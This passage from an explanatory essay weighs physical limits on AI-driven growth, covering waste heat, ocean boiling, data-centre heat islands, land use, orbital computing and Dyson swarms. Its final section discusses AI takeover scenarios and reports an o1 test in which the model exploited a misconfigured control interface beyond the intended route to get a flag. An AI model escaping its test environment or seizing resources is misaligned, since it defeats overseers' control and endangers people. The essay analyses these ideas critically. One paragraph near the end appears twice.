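|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 10 PW | 630 years | 210 years | 13 years |
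| 12°C | 22 PW | 700 years | 240 years | 15 years |
| 42°C | 88 PW | 840 years | 280 years | 17 years |

Solar farms on the ground would run out of land at 6 PW, before the planet got hot enough to reach the higher thresholds. The last column therefore applies only if the economy switched to fusion or to power from space and kept growing at the same pace. Heat would then limit growth almost immediately, because power use would rise from 10 PW to 22 PW in less than two years.

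Balbi and Lingam also limit the energy use of a civilisation that stays on its planet to 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, or about 0.3 to 1 PW. This ceiling can't be right by their own formula, because 1 PW would warm the Earth by only 0.6°C. The sunlight limits they start from differ by hundreds of watts per square metre, and putting such values into their equation gives a ceiling above 1 on the scale. The published numbers look like the result of a unit error. Their 1,000-year figure still holds, because the 6°C threshold alone gives about 960 years.

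The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had earlier worked out a similar limit for microscopic machines, which could use about 10 kilowatts per kilogram. If 10 billion people each ran 16 kilograms of them, the machines would release 1.6 PW of heat, which Freitas thought was enough to melt the polar ice caps.

This heat amounts to 3 W/m², somewhat less than the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Melting the ice would take nearly two centuries even if all the heat went into it. Still, by this calculation, a suitcase of machines for each person could change the climate, and a better energy supply wouldn't help because the machines would still give off the same heat.

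### Boiling the oceans

People who discuss very advanced AI sometimes say that it might boil the oceans. They imagine AI systems in a hurry running as many fusion plants and computers as they could on Earth and letting the planet overheat. Seawater contains enough fuel for this. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that the deuterium in seawater could release 15.8 trillion exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Heating all the seawater to 100°C and evaporating it would take roughly 3.6 billion exajoules, less than a four-thousandth of that. Known uranium deposits couldn't supply enough energy, even in breeder reactors.

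Keeping the Earth's surface at 100°C would take about 220 PW by the formula, or 11,000 times present energy use. Solar panels on the ground could never heat the surface that much, because even if the whole planet, clouds included, absorbed all the sunlight that reached it, the surface would average only about 42°C by the same formula. At 220 PW, even if no heat escaped, warming the oceans to 100°C would take about 75 years, and evaporating them another 450. The water would evaporate from the surface rather than boil, because the weight of the steam would raise the air pressure, and with it the boiling point.

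Much less power could ruin the planet in the same way. Planetary scientists calculate that an atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate only about 280 to 300 W/m² into space, however hot the surface becomes, because the vapour blocks radiation from below. The Earth already absorbs 238 W/m² of sunlight. An extra 40 to 60 W/m², or 20 to 30 PW, might therefore be enough to start a runaway in which the planet keeps heating until the oceans have evaporated. Fusion heat of 20 PW would be close to the threshold, though its exact value is uncertain because dry air over the subtropics lets more heat escape and nobody knows how clouds would respond.

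Nachtrieb and Smith call the point at which waste heat brings the surface to 100°C the "Kelvin limit", and say it could be 67 years away. They set the limit at about 434 PW, nearly twice the figure above, which is too high because they start from 255 kelvin, the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Their larger mistake makes the date too early. They take the recent growth in data centres' electricity use, about 15% a year, and apply it to all the energy humanity uses, 633 exajoules a year.

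If data centres alone grew at 15% a year, starting from 55 GW, they would take about 106 years to reach 434 PW. The correction adds only four decades because growth at that rate closes almost any gap quickly. It is doubtful, though, that the growth would last for a century. At 4.5% a year, about what the IEA's figures imply after 2030, reaching 434 PW would take about 350 years. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that electricity prices and more efficient hardware could slow the growth. Smith works for Bezos's company Blue Origin, and the paper presents solar collectors in space as the obvious next step.

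In *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, David Rosenthal points out that 67 years is an upper bound, since people would die long before the surface reached 100°C. With 15% growth from today's data centres, the 12°C threshold would arrive after about 86 years, two decades before the Kelvin limit. Rosenthal also thinks the calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the new data centres, but the 633 exajoules already include it.

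### Is AI already overheating the planet?

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect an irreversible ecological collapse once the world passes 1.5°C of warming, which they calculate will happen in less than seven years. They think 0.3°C of warming remains before that point. Multiplying this by the heat needed to warm the climate by one degree, 4.76 × 10²³ joules, gives a "buffer" of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth is currently gaining heat at 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, which would use up the buffer in 6.5 years.

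The division is correct, but the result has almost nothing to do with AI. The Earth is gaining that heat mainly because of greenhouse gases, as Zhu and Zhu acknowledge, and they describe AI's own heat as "currently a minor factor". The world's data centres release about 0.0001 W/m² of heat, less than a ten-thousandth of the imbalance. Switching them all off would extend the 6.5 years by four to five hours, not counting the effect of carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply them. That carbon dioxide matters more because it keeps trapping heat long after the heat from the electricity has escaped.

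Zhu and Zhu also warn that unrestrained AI growth could use up the buffer in four or five years. By their own figures, AI would have to release more than 200 TW on average over that period, more than ten times humanity's total energy use. The risk of serious and sometimes irreversible damage rises with every fraction of a degree of warming, but the whole climate does not collapse once warming passes 1.5°C.

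*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), the first part of the series, argues that the Earth already radiates heat at close to its maximum rate. The approximate maximum, 280 to 300 W/m² for a very wet atmosphere, is well above what the Earth radiates now. Below that limit, a warmer surface sends more heat into space.

Their method is more useful for the economies described earlier. An economy releasing 6 PW of added heat would put 1.9 × 10²³ joules into the climate every year. That would use up their buffer in nine months and at first warm the surface by roughly 0.4°C a year, compared with about 0.2°C or 0.3°C a decade today. If an industrial explosion ran on fusion, people would notice the heat within a few years of the economy reaching that scale, well before the climate settled at its new temperature.

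Data centres can warm their surroundings even though they barely affect the global average temperature. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' et al., 2026) used satellite records of thousands of sites and found that the land surface warmed by an average of 2°C after a data centre opened. It also reported increases of up to 9°C at some sites, a measurable effect as far as 10 km away, and 340 million people affected.

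Andy Masley, who writes about AI's effects on the environment, called the study the worst research he had read on the subject. His main objection is that the satellites measured the temperature of surfaces, not of the air people breathe, which might not warm noticeably. On a sunny day, a roof or car park can easily be 20°C hotter than grass. Each satellite pixel is about half a kilometre across, so paving or roofing a tenth of it would raise its average by 2°C, whether the building was a data centre or a supermarket.

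He also calculated that exhaust heat from a 100 MW data centre would supply at most 12.5 W/m² to the ground within 1.6 km, even if none of the heat rose or blew away. He estimates that only 2% to 5% of the heat would reach the ground there, enough to explain 1% to 3% of the warming that the satellites recorded.

Masley's explanation doesn't fit the timing of the temperature rise. The temperature jumps when a data centre starts operating, but a building site should get hotter gradually as workers put up roofs and lay tarmac. Masley first suggested that roofs went on last, then withdrew this after people who knew more about architecture told him that roofs were probably not the cause. He now calls the jump a mystery. Exhaust heat doesn't explain it well either, since operators usually take months or years to fill a data centre with servers. The opening dates in the study's database may be unreliable.

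Direct measurements of air temperature support a much smaller effect, though one larger than Masley's argument might suggest. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centres of 36 to 169 MW near Phoenix in 2025. Air downwind of the centres was 0.7°C to 0.9°C warmer on average than air upwind, and at times more than 2°C warmer. The effect was detectable for about 500 metres. Summer heat already kills people in Phoenix, so this is a good reason to keep data centres away from houses or surround them with parkland, but this local warming barely affects the temperature of the planet.

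### Farmland, water and wild species

Solar panels could harm life on land more directly than heat does, by taking up the land it lives on. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists solar projects that have accompanied the growth of data centres in the United States. Apple's Radian project in Texas covers 2,300 acres for a peak capacity of 300 MW, and one planned in Nevada would cover 3,500 acres of public desert for 500 MW. If Radian averages a quarter of its peak, it supplies about 8 W/m², so a data centre running on farms like it would need about 50% more land than Handmer estimates.

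How much farming could continue depends on how builders lay out the panels. Farmers already graze sheep between rows of panels, and some crops do well in partial shade under raised ones. But the plastic film that machines would staple to the ground would block almost all light and rain, killing the plants beneath it. Crops take up about 11% of the world's land and grazing another 20% or so. Planners could protect farming at first by beginning with deserts and poor pasture, but panels on all land would end outdoor farming.

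Full coverage would also release a lot of carbon. Land plants hold roughly 450 billion tonnes of it, about half as much as the atmosphere does, and soils hold several times more. If the plants under the panels rotted or burned, their carbon alone could warm the planet about half as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide, until the oceans absorbed some of it. The builders could avoid some of this warming by burying the wood. Even without new oxygen from plants, the atmosphere contains enough to last everyone alive today for hundreds of thousands of years.

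Cooling could need more water than the world's rivers carry. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so removing 6 PW of heat by evaporation alone would use about 79,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, roughly twice the 40,000 or so that rivers deliver to the sea. Data centres at this scale would have to use seawater for cooling, or air, as the Phoenix centres mostly do. Air cooling works less well in hot deserts, though, where much of the solar power would be.

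Covering the ground would also change rainfall. About two-fifths of the rain that falls on land comes from moisture that soil and plants released, often far upwind. If panels sealed off a large part of a continent, inland areas could dry out even where nobody had built anything.

For wild species, ecologists have a rule of thumb for habitat loss. The number of species S that an area A can support follows roughly

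S = cA^z

where c depends on the region and z is often around 0.25. Losing half of a habitat eventually costs about 16% of the species that live only there, and losing 90% costs about 44%. The rule is crude. A reserve in the right place can save far more species than the formula suggests, while cutting the same area into small fragments can save far fewer. Deserts are not empty either, and a species that lives in only one valley can disappear under a single solar farm. But the curve does suggest that the last tenth of wild land is worth much more to wildlife than the first tenth a developer takes.

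People might be able to do without farmland, because crops turn sunlight into food very inefficiently. Factories can use electricity to make hydrogen from water, and some bacteria that live on hydrogen can be made into an edible powder rich in protein. In 2021 Dorian Leger and colleagues calculated that, per hectare, using solar panels to grow such bacteria could produce around ten times as much protein as soybeans, the best protein crop, and at least twice as many calories as any staple crop.

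A person needs about 107 watts of food energy. If a factory turned 20% of its electricity into food, feeding everyone alive would take about 4.4 TW. Solar farms of the kind Handmer describes could supply this from 366,000 square kilometres, about the area of Germany and 0.25% of the world's land. Growing ordinary crops indoors under lamps would take far more electricity. If the lamps and plants together turned 1.5% of it into food, each person would need about 7 kW, and the solar farms would cover over 3% of the world's land.

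So even a world mostly covered in panels could in principle feed its people, but the industry that would do it barely exists. The Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory in 2024 designed to make 160 tonnes of bacterial powder a year, enough calories for fewer than 1,000 people. Such factories would also need nitrogen, phosphorus and other nutrients, and a diet of one powder would lack some of what people need. Even with hundreds of times more energy than the world produces now, people would starve if farms closed before the replacements were ready or if the factories couldn't get electricity.

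## Would the computing move to space instead?

Computers in orbit would need no farmland, river water or local planning permission. Their main attraction is near-constant sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night around the planet and almost never enters the Earth's shadow, so it needs hardly any batteries. Its panels receive 1,361 watts per square metre nearly all the time, almost seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground.

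Advocates quote different figures for the advantage of solar panels in orbit. Musk says they are five times as effective there as on the ground, according to *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026). *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Project Suncatcher, Google's research on computing in orbit, gives a figure of up to eight times. The two figures are compatible, because five is about right for the best deserts and eight for cloudier places further from the equator.

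In an interview on 5 February 2026, Musk predicted that space would be "the most economically compelling place to put AI" by February 2029, and probably closer to August 2028. He also expected that by 2031 SpaceX would be launching more AI computing every year than the total then running on Earth. His reasons included the extra sunlight in space, and slow permits and gas turbine shortages on the ground.

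### What companies have launched so far

Very little of this hardware is in orbit yet. The American startup Starcloud launched one Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its own AI chips, which together have about the computing power of one server. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool.

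Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Google has also booked a flight on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket. Starcloud hasn't launched a second spacecraft, but investors valued it at $2.3 billion in August, according to *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (Jewett, 2026).

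SpaceX has the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved its application for Starmind, a constellation of up to one million data-centre satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* reports that SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040. Six days after the approval, Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin AI computer redesigned for space with SpaceX's help, according to Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*.

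Each satellite would use 175 kW on average, according to *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, an article on the investment site Live Trading News. The full constellation would use 175 GW, about three times what the world's data centres averaged in 2025 and more than the IEA projects for them in 2035. That is only 0.003% of the 6 PW that solar panels on all land could supply.

### Getting rid of the heat

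On Earth, air or water carries a chip's heat away. In a vacuum, a satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. A flat radiator that sheds heat from both faces gets rid of

P = 2εσAT⁴

where A is its area, T its temperature in kelvin, σ the same radiation constant as in the Earth's energy balance, and ε a measure of how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good coating. At 60°C, or 333 kelvin, each square metre sheds about 1,250 watts. One megawatt of computing therefore needs about 800 square metres of radiator, the area of three tennis courts. The Earth's own infrared glow warms the radiator slightly, which raises the figure to around 870.

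Solar panels for the same megawatt would cover about 3,700 square metres, so the radiator isn't the largest part of the satellite. A hotter radiator can be much smaller. Ignoring heat absorbed from the Earth, it would cover 1,330 square metres at 20°C but only 630 at 80°C.

At full power, the radiators on SpaceX's planned satellites would get too hot for most processors. Each satellite would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiator and up to 250 kW of solar power, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The radiator would have to run at about 80°C at 175 kW, and at about 113°C at 250 kW. SpaceX could use full power only in short bursts, or add heat pumps, which would use some of the electricity. Musk has also shown a satellite called AI1 with a 120 kW computing payload, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s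 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. With the same radiator, that satellite could run at 48°C, which processors can easily tolerate.

### Radiation, repair and data links

Google tested its chips' resistance to radiation in a proton beam. A well-shielded chip in the planned orbit would receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, and everything else still worked at 15,000, the highest dose tested. Radiation therefore seems unlikely to destroy the chips during a mission.

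Radiation would cause errors, though. A particle can flip a bit without the computer noticing, and the tests suggest that this would happen about nine times a year in each chip. For a chip that answers one query a second, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate one failure in about three million answers, which they consider probably acceptable. Errors are a bigger problem when training an AI model because thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have an undetected error about every six minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say training needs more study.

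Nobody could replace a broken chip in space, at least at first. *AI Infrastructure in Space (2026)*, an engineering review, notes that data centres on Earth rely on human maintenance. The simplest substitute for maintenance is to launch spares, which adds weight and cost.

Training also requires chips to exchange data much faster than satellites normally do. Commercial laser links between satellites carry up to 100 gigabits per second, and Google wants about 10,000. It proposes flying 81 satellites in a cluster with a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. A laser beam spreads little over that distance, so the receiver gets enough light for equipment like that in ordinary data centres. A laboratory version of the link has reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction.

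Links to the ground are slower. Google cites a record of 200 gigabits per second, which NASA set in 2023. That is enough for several million short text answers every second, but it would be barely enough for a cluster generating video.

### A million satellites

About 15,000 satellites are now in orbit, according to Conley in *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*. Starmind would multiply that number by more than 60. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year and dispose of 550 old ones every day.

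Disposal is easier in low orbits, where thin air slows a dead satellite until it burns up. At 1,000 km, a dead satellite can stay up for centuries. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan below 600 km but wants a final plan before the company deploys anything higher. According to the Russian-language report *Орбита не резиновая (2026)*, SpaceX's documents place 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 km. If that is still the design, nearly the whole constellation still needs this second approval. The FCC also postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to move some old satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun.

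The worst case is Kessler syndrome, in which debris from one collision causes further collisions. This could ruin the data centres' own orbits. Tom's Hardware warns that it could also trap humanity on Earth for decades, but that is probably an exaggeration, since a rocket crosses the crowded altitudes in minutes.

Amazon and Viasat, which run competing satellite businesses, asked the FCC to reject the plan, as did the American Astronomical Society. The society warns that the satellites' waste heat would brighten the infrared sky and interfere with sensitive instruments. Conley also quotes environmental groups that object to the FCC approving the plan without an environmental review.

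### What computing in orbit would cost

Google's paper compares the cost of launching a satellite's power supply with the cost of buying electricity on the ground. Its example is SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini, a communications satellite that weighs 575 kg, has about 28 kW of solar panels and lasts five years. The table extends the calculation to other launch prices.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt per year |
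|---|---|
| $2,900 (top of the current range) | $11,900 |
| $1,500 (bottom of the current range) | $6,200 |
| $300 | $1,200 |
| $200 | $810 |
| $60 | $250 |

Electricity for an American data centre costs between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt per year. Launching a data centre into space would cost a comparable amount if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which Google's team thinks could happen around 2035. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. When it introduced Falcon Heavy, it had launched 400 tonnes and the price was $1,800 per kilogram. If the trend continued from there, reaching $200 would take another 370,000 tonnes. Starship, SpaceX's new large rocket, could launch that much in ten years with about 180 flights a year, if each carried 200 tonnes.

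This estimate is sensitive to the learning rate. At 18%, the bottom of the range that Google's team found, SpaceX would have to launch about 860,000 tonnes. SpaceX could also afford to launch its own data centres well before it offered other customers a price of $200 per kilogram, because it would pay only what the launch costs. The team calculates that Starship launches could cost the company $60 per kilogram if it reused each part ten times.

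The comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite, as the paper acknowledges. It also compares the cost of launch with the cost of electricity, which is a small part of the cost of computing. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and draws 12 kW costs about $7,100 per kilowatt per year over five years. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds $700. Free power would therefore save only about 9%, and losing a tenth of the chips to faults that nobody could repair would cancel the saving.

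Published estimates disagree about whether computing in orbit would be cheaper than on the ground. In a 2024 white paper, Starcloud's founders estimated that running a 40 MW data centre for ten years would cost $8.2 million in orbit and $167 million on the ground, excluding the chips. In late 2025 the aerospace engineer Andrew McCalip calculated that orbit would cost roughly three times as much as the ground. Much of the gap comes from assumptions about weight and hardware prices. Starcloud allowed $5 million for a single launch and $2 million for all the solar panels. If the hardware weighed as much per kilowatt as a Starlink satellite, it would weigh about 820 tonnes and need at least four Starship launches. McCalip's estimate looks closer to what anyone could build soon, and unlike Starcloud, he is not selling orbital data centres.

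### How Musk's forecast stands

In December 2026, 20 to 26 months remained in Musk's forecast. SpaceX's chief operating officer, Gwynne Shotwell, said in September that the company would deploy "supercompute in space" in 2027, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. Starship is making progress but does not yet fly routinely. In November its launch tower caught a returning ship in mid-air, a day after the booster exploded.

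Musk said that his five-year prediction would require about 10,000 launches a year. If each launch carried 200 tonnes and the satellites weighed as much per kilowatt as a Starlink, those launches would carry about 97 GW of satellites a year. That is close to the average power that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030, so his arithmetic is consistent. But SpaceX's record at the time of the interview was 165 launches in a year, with much smaller rockets.

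Other executives expect it to take longer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said data centres in space would seem normal in "a decade or so", according to Fortune, and Bezos has said gigawatt-scale ones will take ten years or more. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, pointed out that racks of servers are heavy and concluded "maybe". SpaceX could well have useful AI satellites in orbit by early 2029. They are much less likely to be cheaper than data centres on the ground, because launch prices would have to fall roughly tenfold and the satellites would have to be nearly as cheap as buildings.

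### Shulman's heat argument

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, expects computing to leave the Earth for a different reason. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he describes an automated economy that copies itself until it runs short of some natural resource. On Earth, it might run out of places for solar panels. It could then build nuclear plants, but the heat from too many of them would overheat the planet.

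Shulman estimates that the Earth could sustain about a million watts per person. With computers as efficient as the brain, this would run the equivalent of 50,000 human brains per person. The rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat. Computers can send their results home by radio or laser, so computing is the obvious industry to move to space. He adds that a rich society might move it anyway to protect nature, and that governments could divide the Earth's limited capacity to shed heat into quotas.

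Shulman's budget of a million watts per person comes to about 8 PW. If nuclear plants supplied it, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives nearly 5°C of warming before feedbacks, so people who cared about the climate would want computing to move to space well before it used that much power. The computers' owners would have less reason to move them, because computers can run in air far hotter than people can survive, and cooling would cost only a little more as the planet warmed. Heat would therefore push computing off the Earth only if somebody enforced a limit.

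Low orbit wouldn't relieve the heating much either. From 650 km up, the Earth fills so much of the sky that about a quarter of the infrared from a satellite's panels and radiators would reach it. Panels absorb roughly four watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity, and in a dawn-dusk orbit most of that light would otherwise have missed the planet. Each watt of computing would therefore add about one watt of heat to the Earth. That would be negligible for Starmind's 175 GW, but petawatts of computing would need a much higher orbit. Google also expects the dawn-dusk band to hold only terawatts. At the height of geostationary satellites, about 36,000 km, less than 1% of the heat would reach the Earth.

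Rivalry might make countries expand into space before heat became a problem. Shulman points out that machines that double 12 times in a year multiply 4,096-fold, so a country with a one-year lead could occupy the Moon and the asteroids before anyone else arrived. Its rivals might later match its technology but never recover the lost resources.

### From satellites to a Dyson swarm

Rockets couldn't carry enough equipment from Earth to supply petawatts of power. Satellites producing 6 PW would weigh about 120 billion tonnes if they had the same weight per kilowatt as Starlink satellites, and launching them would take some 600 million Starship flights. Much lighter designs might cut the weight tenfold, but builders would still need to get most of the material in space.

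Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out one way to do this in "Eternity in six hours" (2013), a paper about how quickly a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. The title refers to the time the Sun would take to release enough energy to launch the probes. To capture that energy, the civilisation would first turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Mercury is suitable because it has plenty of metal, weak gravity and an orbit close to the Sun.

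The process starts with one square kilometre of collectors on Mercury's surface. They power machines that mine rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories there turn it into thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines, and the extra power goes back into mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy;
- a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram;
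- half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors;
- the material takes five years to go from the ground to a working collector.

On these assumptions the machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

Energy is hardly a constraint. Half of Mercury's mass, spread around the Sun at Mercury's distance, comes to about 3.9 kg per square metre. At the assumed efficiencies, a square metre of collector could supply enough energy to lift the material for another in under three days. The five-year delay therefore limits the speed of construction. By a rough calculation, cutting it to one year would reduce the total time to little more than a decade.

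The delay is a guess, and so is the assumption that machines could run the whole process without people. No spacecraft has made a soft landing on Mercury. The calculation also covers only mirrors and simple engines. A swarm that did any computing would need chips, which have a far longer supply chain. The paper makes a good case that physics allows a Dyson swarm within decades of the first self-copying factory on Mercury, but it can't show when anyone will build that factory. A complete swarm would also shade the Earth unless its builders left a gap.

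### Whether orbit would come before a covered Earth

If data centres grow as the IEA projects, computing in orbit could become affordable long before they take up much land. Even if data centres ran entirely on solar farms like those Handmer describes, in 2035 they would need about 11,000 square kilometres, less than 0.01% of the world's land. Google expects launch prices to reach $200 per kilogram at about the same time. Companies moving to orbit then would be doing so to avoid slow grid connections and local opposition, since there would still be plenty of desert.

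Companies would keep building data centres on the ground even if launches became cheap. Electricity is such a small part of the cost that neither location would have a decisive advantage, and a company that needed more computing would probably use both. Companies would build in orbit instead of on the ground only where voters or governments refused to allow more data centres.

An industrial explosion would favour the ground at first. The plastic-film solar system with batteries takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. A Starship burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane to lift 200 tonnes, or nearly 300 megajoules per kilogram of payload. A satellite with a Starlink's weight per kilowatt would need about ten weeks to generate as much energy as its launch used, not counting the energy used to build it. An economy trying to double every few weeks, perhaps because of an arms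 race, would therefore cover the nearest desert with solar panels before launching much into space.

Moving the computers would also leave most of the industry behind, because computing is only a small part of Binder's automated economy. The mines, chip factories and launch sites would stay on Earth. If Starmind's satellites weighed as much per kilowatt as a Starlink, keeping it at full strength would take about 5,000 Starship flights a year, or 14 a day, from coasts where people live and fish.

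This would change once mines and factories in space could copy themselves. The Earth's land could add only 6 PW to an economy with access to the Sun's 386 billion PW, so there would be little reason to cover it. But Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years begin only when the first factory on Mercury is working, while an automated economy growing at 0.48 a year could cover the Earth's land in about 24 years. Unless somebody protected the land in the meantime, solar panels could cover it before space became the better option.

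This would change once mines and factories in space could copy themselves. The Earth's land could add only 6 PW to an economy with access to the Sun's 386 billion PW, so covering it would hardly be worthwhile. But Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year timeline starts only once the first factory on Mercury is working, while an automated economy growing at 0.48 a year could cover the Earth's land in about 24 years. Unless somebody protected the land, panels could cover it before the computing could move to space.

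## Would AI systems that had taken power spare the Earth?

After an AI takeover, the AI systems would decide whether to protect the land. Some people find this less alarming than it sounds, because the Earth is such a small part of the solar system. Machines with access to the Sun's whole output could leave the Earth alone and give up only a tiny fraction of that energy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes this argument in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He says it is common among effective accelerationists, or "e/accs", who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He agrees that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth, but thinks that one that didn't care about people still wouldn't spare it.

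### The price of a little sunlight

The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with radius R. By the time the light has travelled the distance d to the Earth, it has spread over a whole sphere of radius d, so the Earth's share is

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky got his figure from an AI model and checked only its order of magnitude, but it is right. Dividing the 173,000 TW that the planet intercepts by the Sun's 386 billion PW gives the same answer.

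He compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77. Arnault could send you $77 without noticing, but he won't, because he has no particular wish to. Readers objected that Arnault has given millions to charity. Yudkowsky replies that he meant only that Arnault spends money on his own goals, and being rich doesn't make him spend it on yours. One reader thought a fairer comparison would be a founder who loses a company in a hostile takeover and asks to keep the $77 a year it used to earn. Many billionaires would probably agree to that out of some sense of decency, but the dispute is over whether the AI would have any.

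The builders of a real Dyson swarm might have to give up more than 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Because the Sun appears as a disc from the Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 860,000 km across to keep the whole disc visible. About one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light would pass through the gap. Most of that would miss the Earth, though collectors further out could catch it. The gap would also have to follow the Earth around its orbit, perhaps with each collector turning edge-on as it passed between the Earth and the Sun. This would take few resources, but the builders would have to do it deliberately.

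Without a gap in the swarm, the Earth would go dark and its plants would die. The planet might not get very cold, because the swarm would have to radiate the captured energy as heat, and some of that would reach the Earth.

Keeping people alive could take far less energy than keeping the Earth sunny. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 GW would be enough for everyone, about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Making food in factories would raise this to around 4.4 TW, still a tiny share of that sunlight. He concludes that the size of the solar system hardly matters to the argument, because in a much smaller solar system or a bigger one, people's survival would depend on whether the AI cared about them.

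That seems correct. (He also rejects the idea that people could buy their sunlight through trade, on the grounds that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone enough to live on.)

### Whether some AI would want the whole Sun

The essay assumes that at least one AI system would try to take all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, the company would call that a failure and build another. He argues that developers will keep making systems more tenacious because those that persist on hard problems are more profitable than easygoing ones, and that if one company stopped, others would continue. It wouldn't help much if most systems were content with little, because others would still seek more, just as Elon Musk kept building his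 fortune while other people retired after their first million.

Yudkowsky's main example is a test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text called a flag, but the program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start the program with a command that printed the flag. He thinks this persistence came from training the model on difficult questions, which taught it to notice errors, go back and try another approach.

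The example is better evidence that a system can be persistent than that it would seek unlimited resources. o1 took a route nobody intended, but its goal was a single flag, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe it collecting anything more after that. A system could be extremely determined about each task it was given and still have no use for the energy of a second star.

Yudkowsky also gives two technical arguments for expecting AI systems to seek ever more energy. First, an AI designed to stop at a good-enough result might still build a successor that doesn't stop there, since delegating the work to such a successor is an easy way to get a good-enough result. Second, training probably gives a system many goals, and if even one of them is open-ended, more energy will always be useful to it. Even a slight preference against using resources would limit such a system, as it would limit Bostrom's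 paperclip-counting AI, but developers would have to give every powerful system that preference, and it would have to persist when the system modified itself.

### How much time an AI would gain by wrecking the Earth

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI could take the living world as well as the Sun. He recalls that burning everything alive on a square metre would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. This is roughly right for land, where plants hold about 3 kg of carbon per square metre on average, enough to release nearly seven times the energy of a day's sunlight at a sunny site. But an AI could burn them only once, and all the plants on land would supply 6 PW of heat for about a month.

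The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who used to work on alignment at OpenAI, replied in the comments that this gain was negligible. He thought very fast industrial growth would be more likely to kill people by wrecking the climate than by shading the Sun. To keep people alive, an AI would therefore have to slow down a little, and he guessed the delay would be closer to a month than a year. If one AI improved as abruptly as Soares and Yudkowsky expect, he thought the delay would be hours or days.

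Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later made a similar estimate. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he wrote that keeping people alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the comments, he explained that the machines could grow at full speed until they had plenty of industry, pause to build shelters and move people into them, and then continue. Leaving the Earth undamaged and growing in space instead would take longer, but he expected a delay of less than three years and probably less than one.

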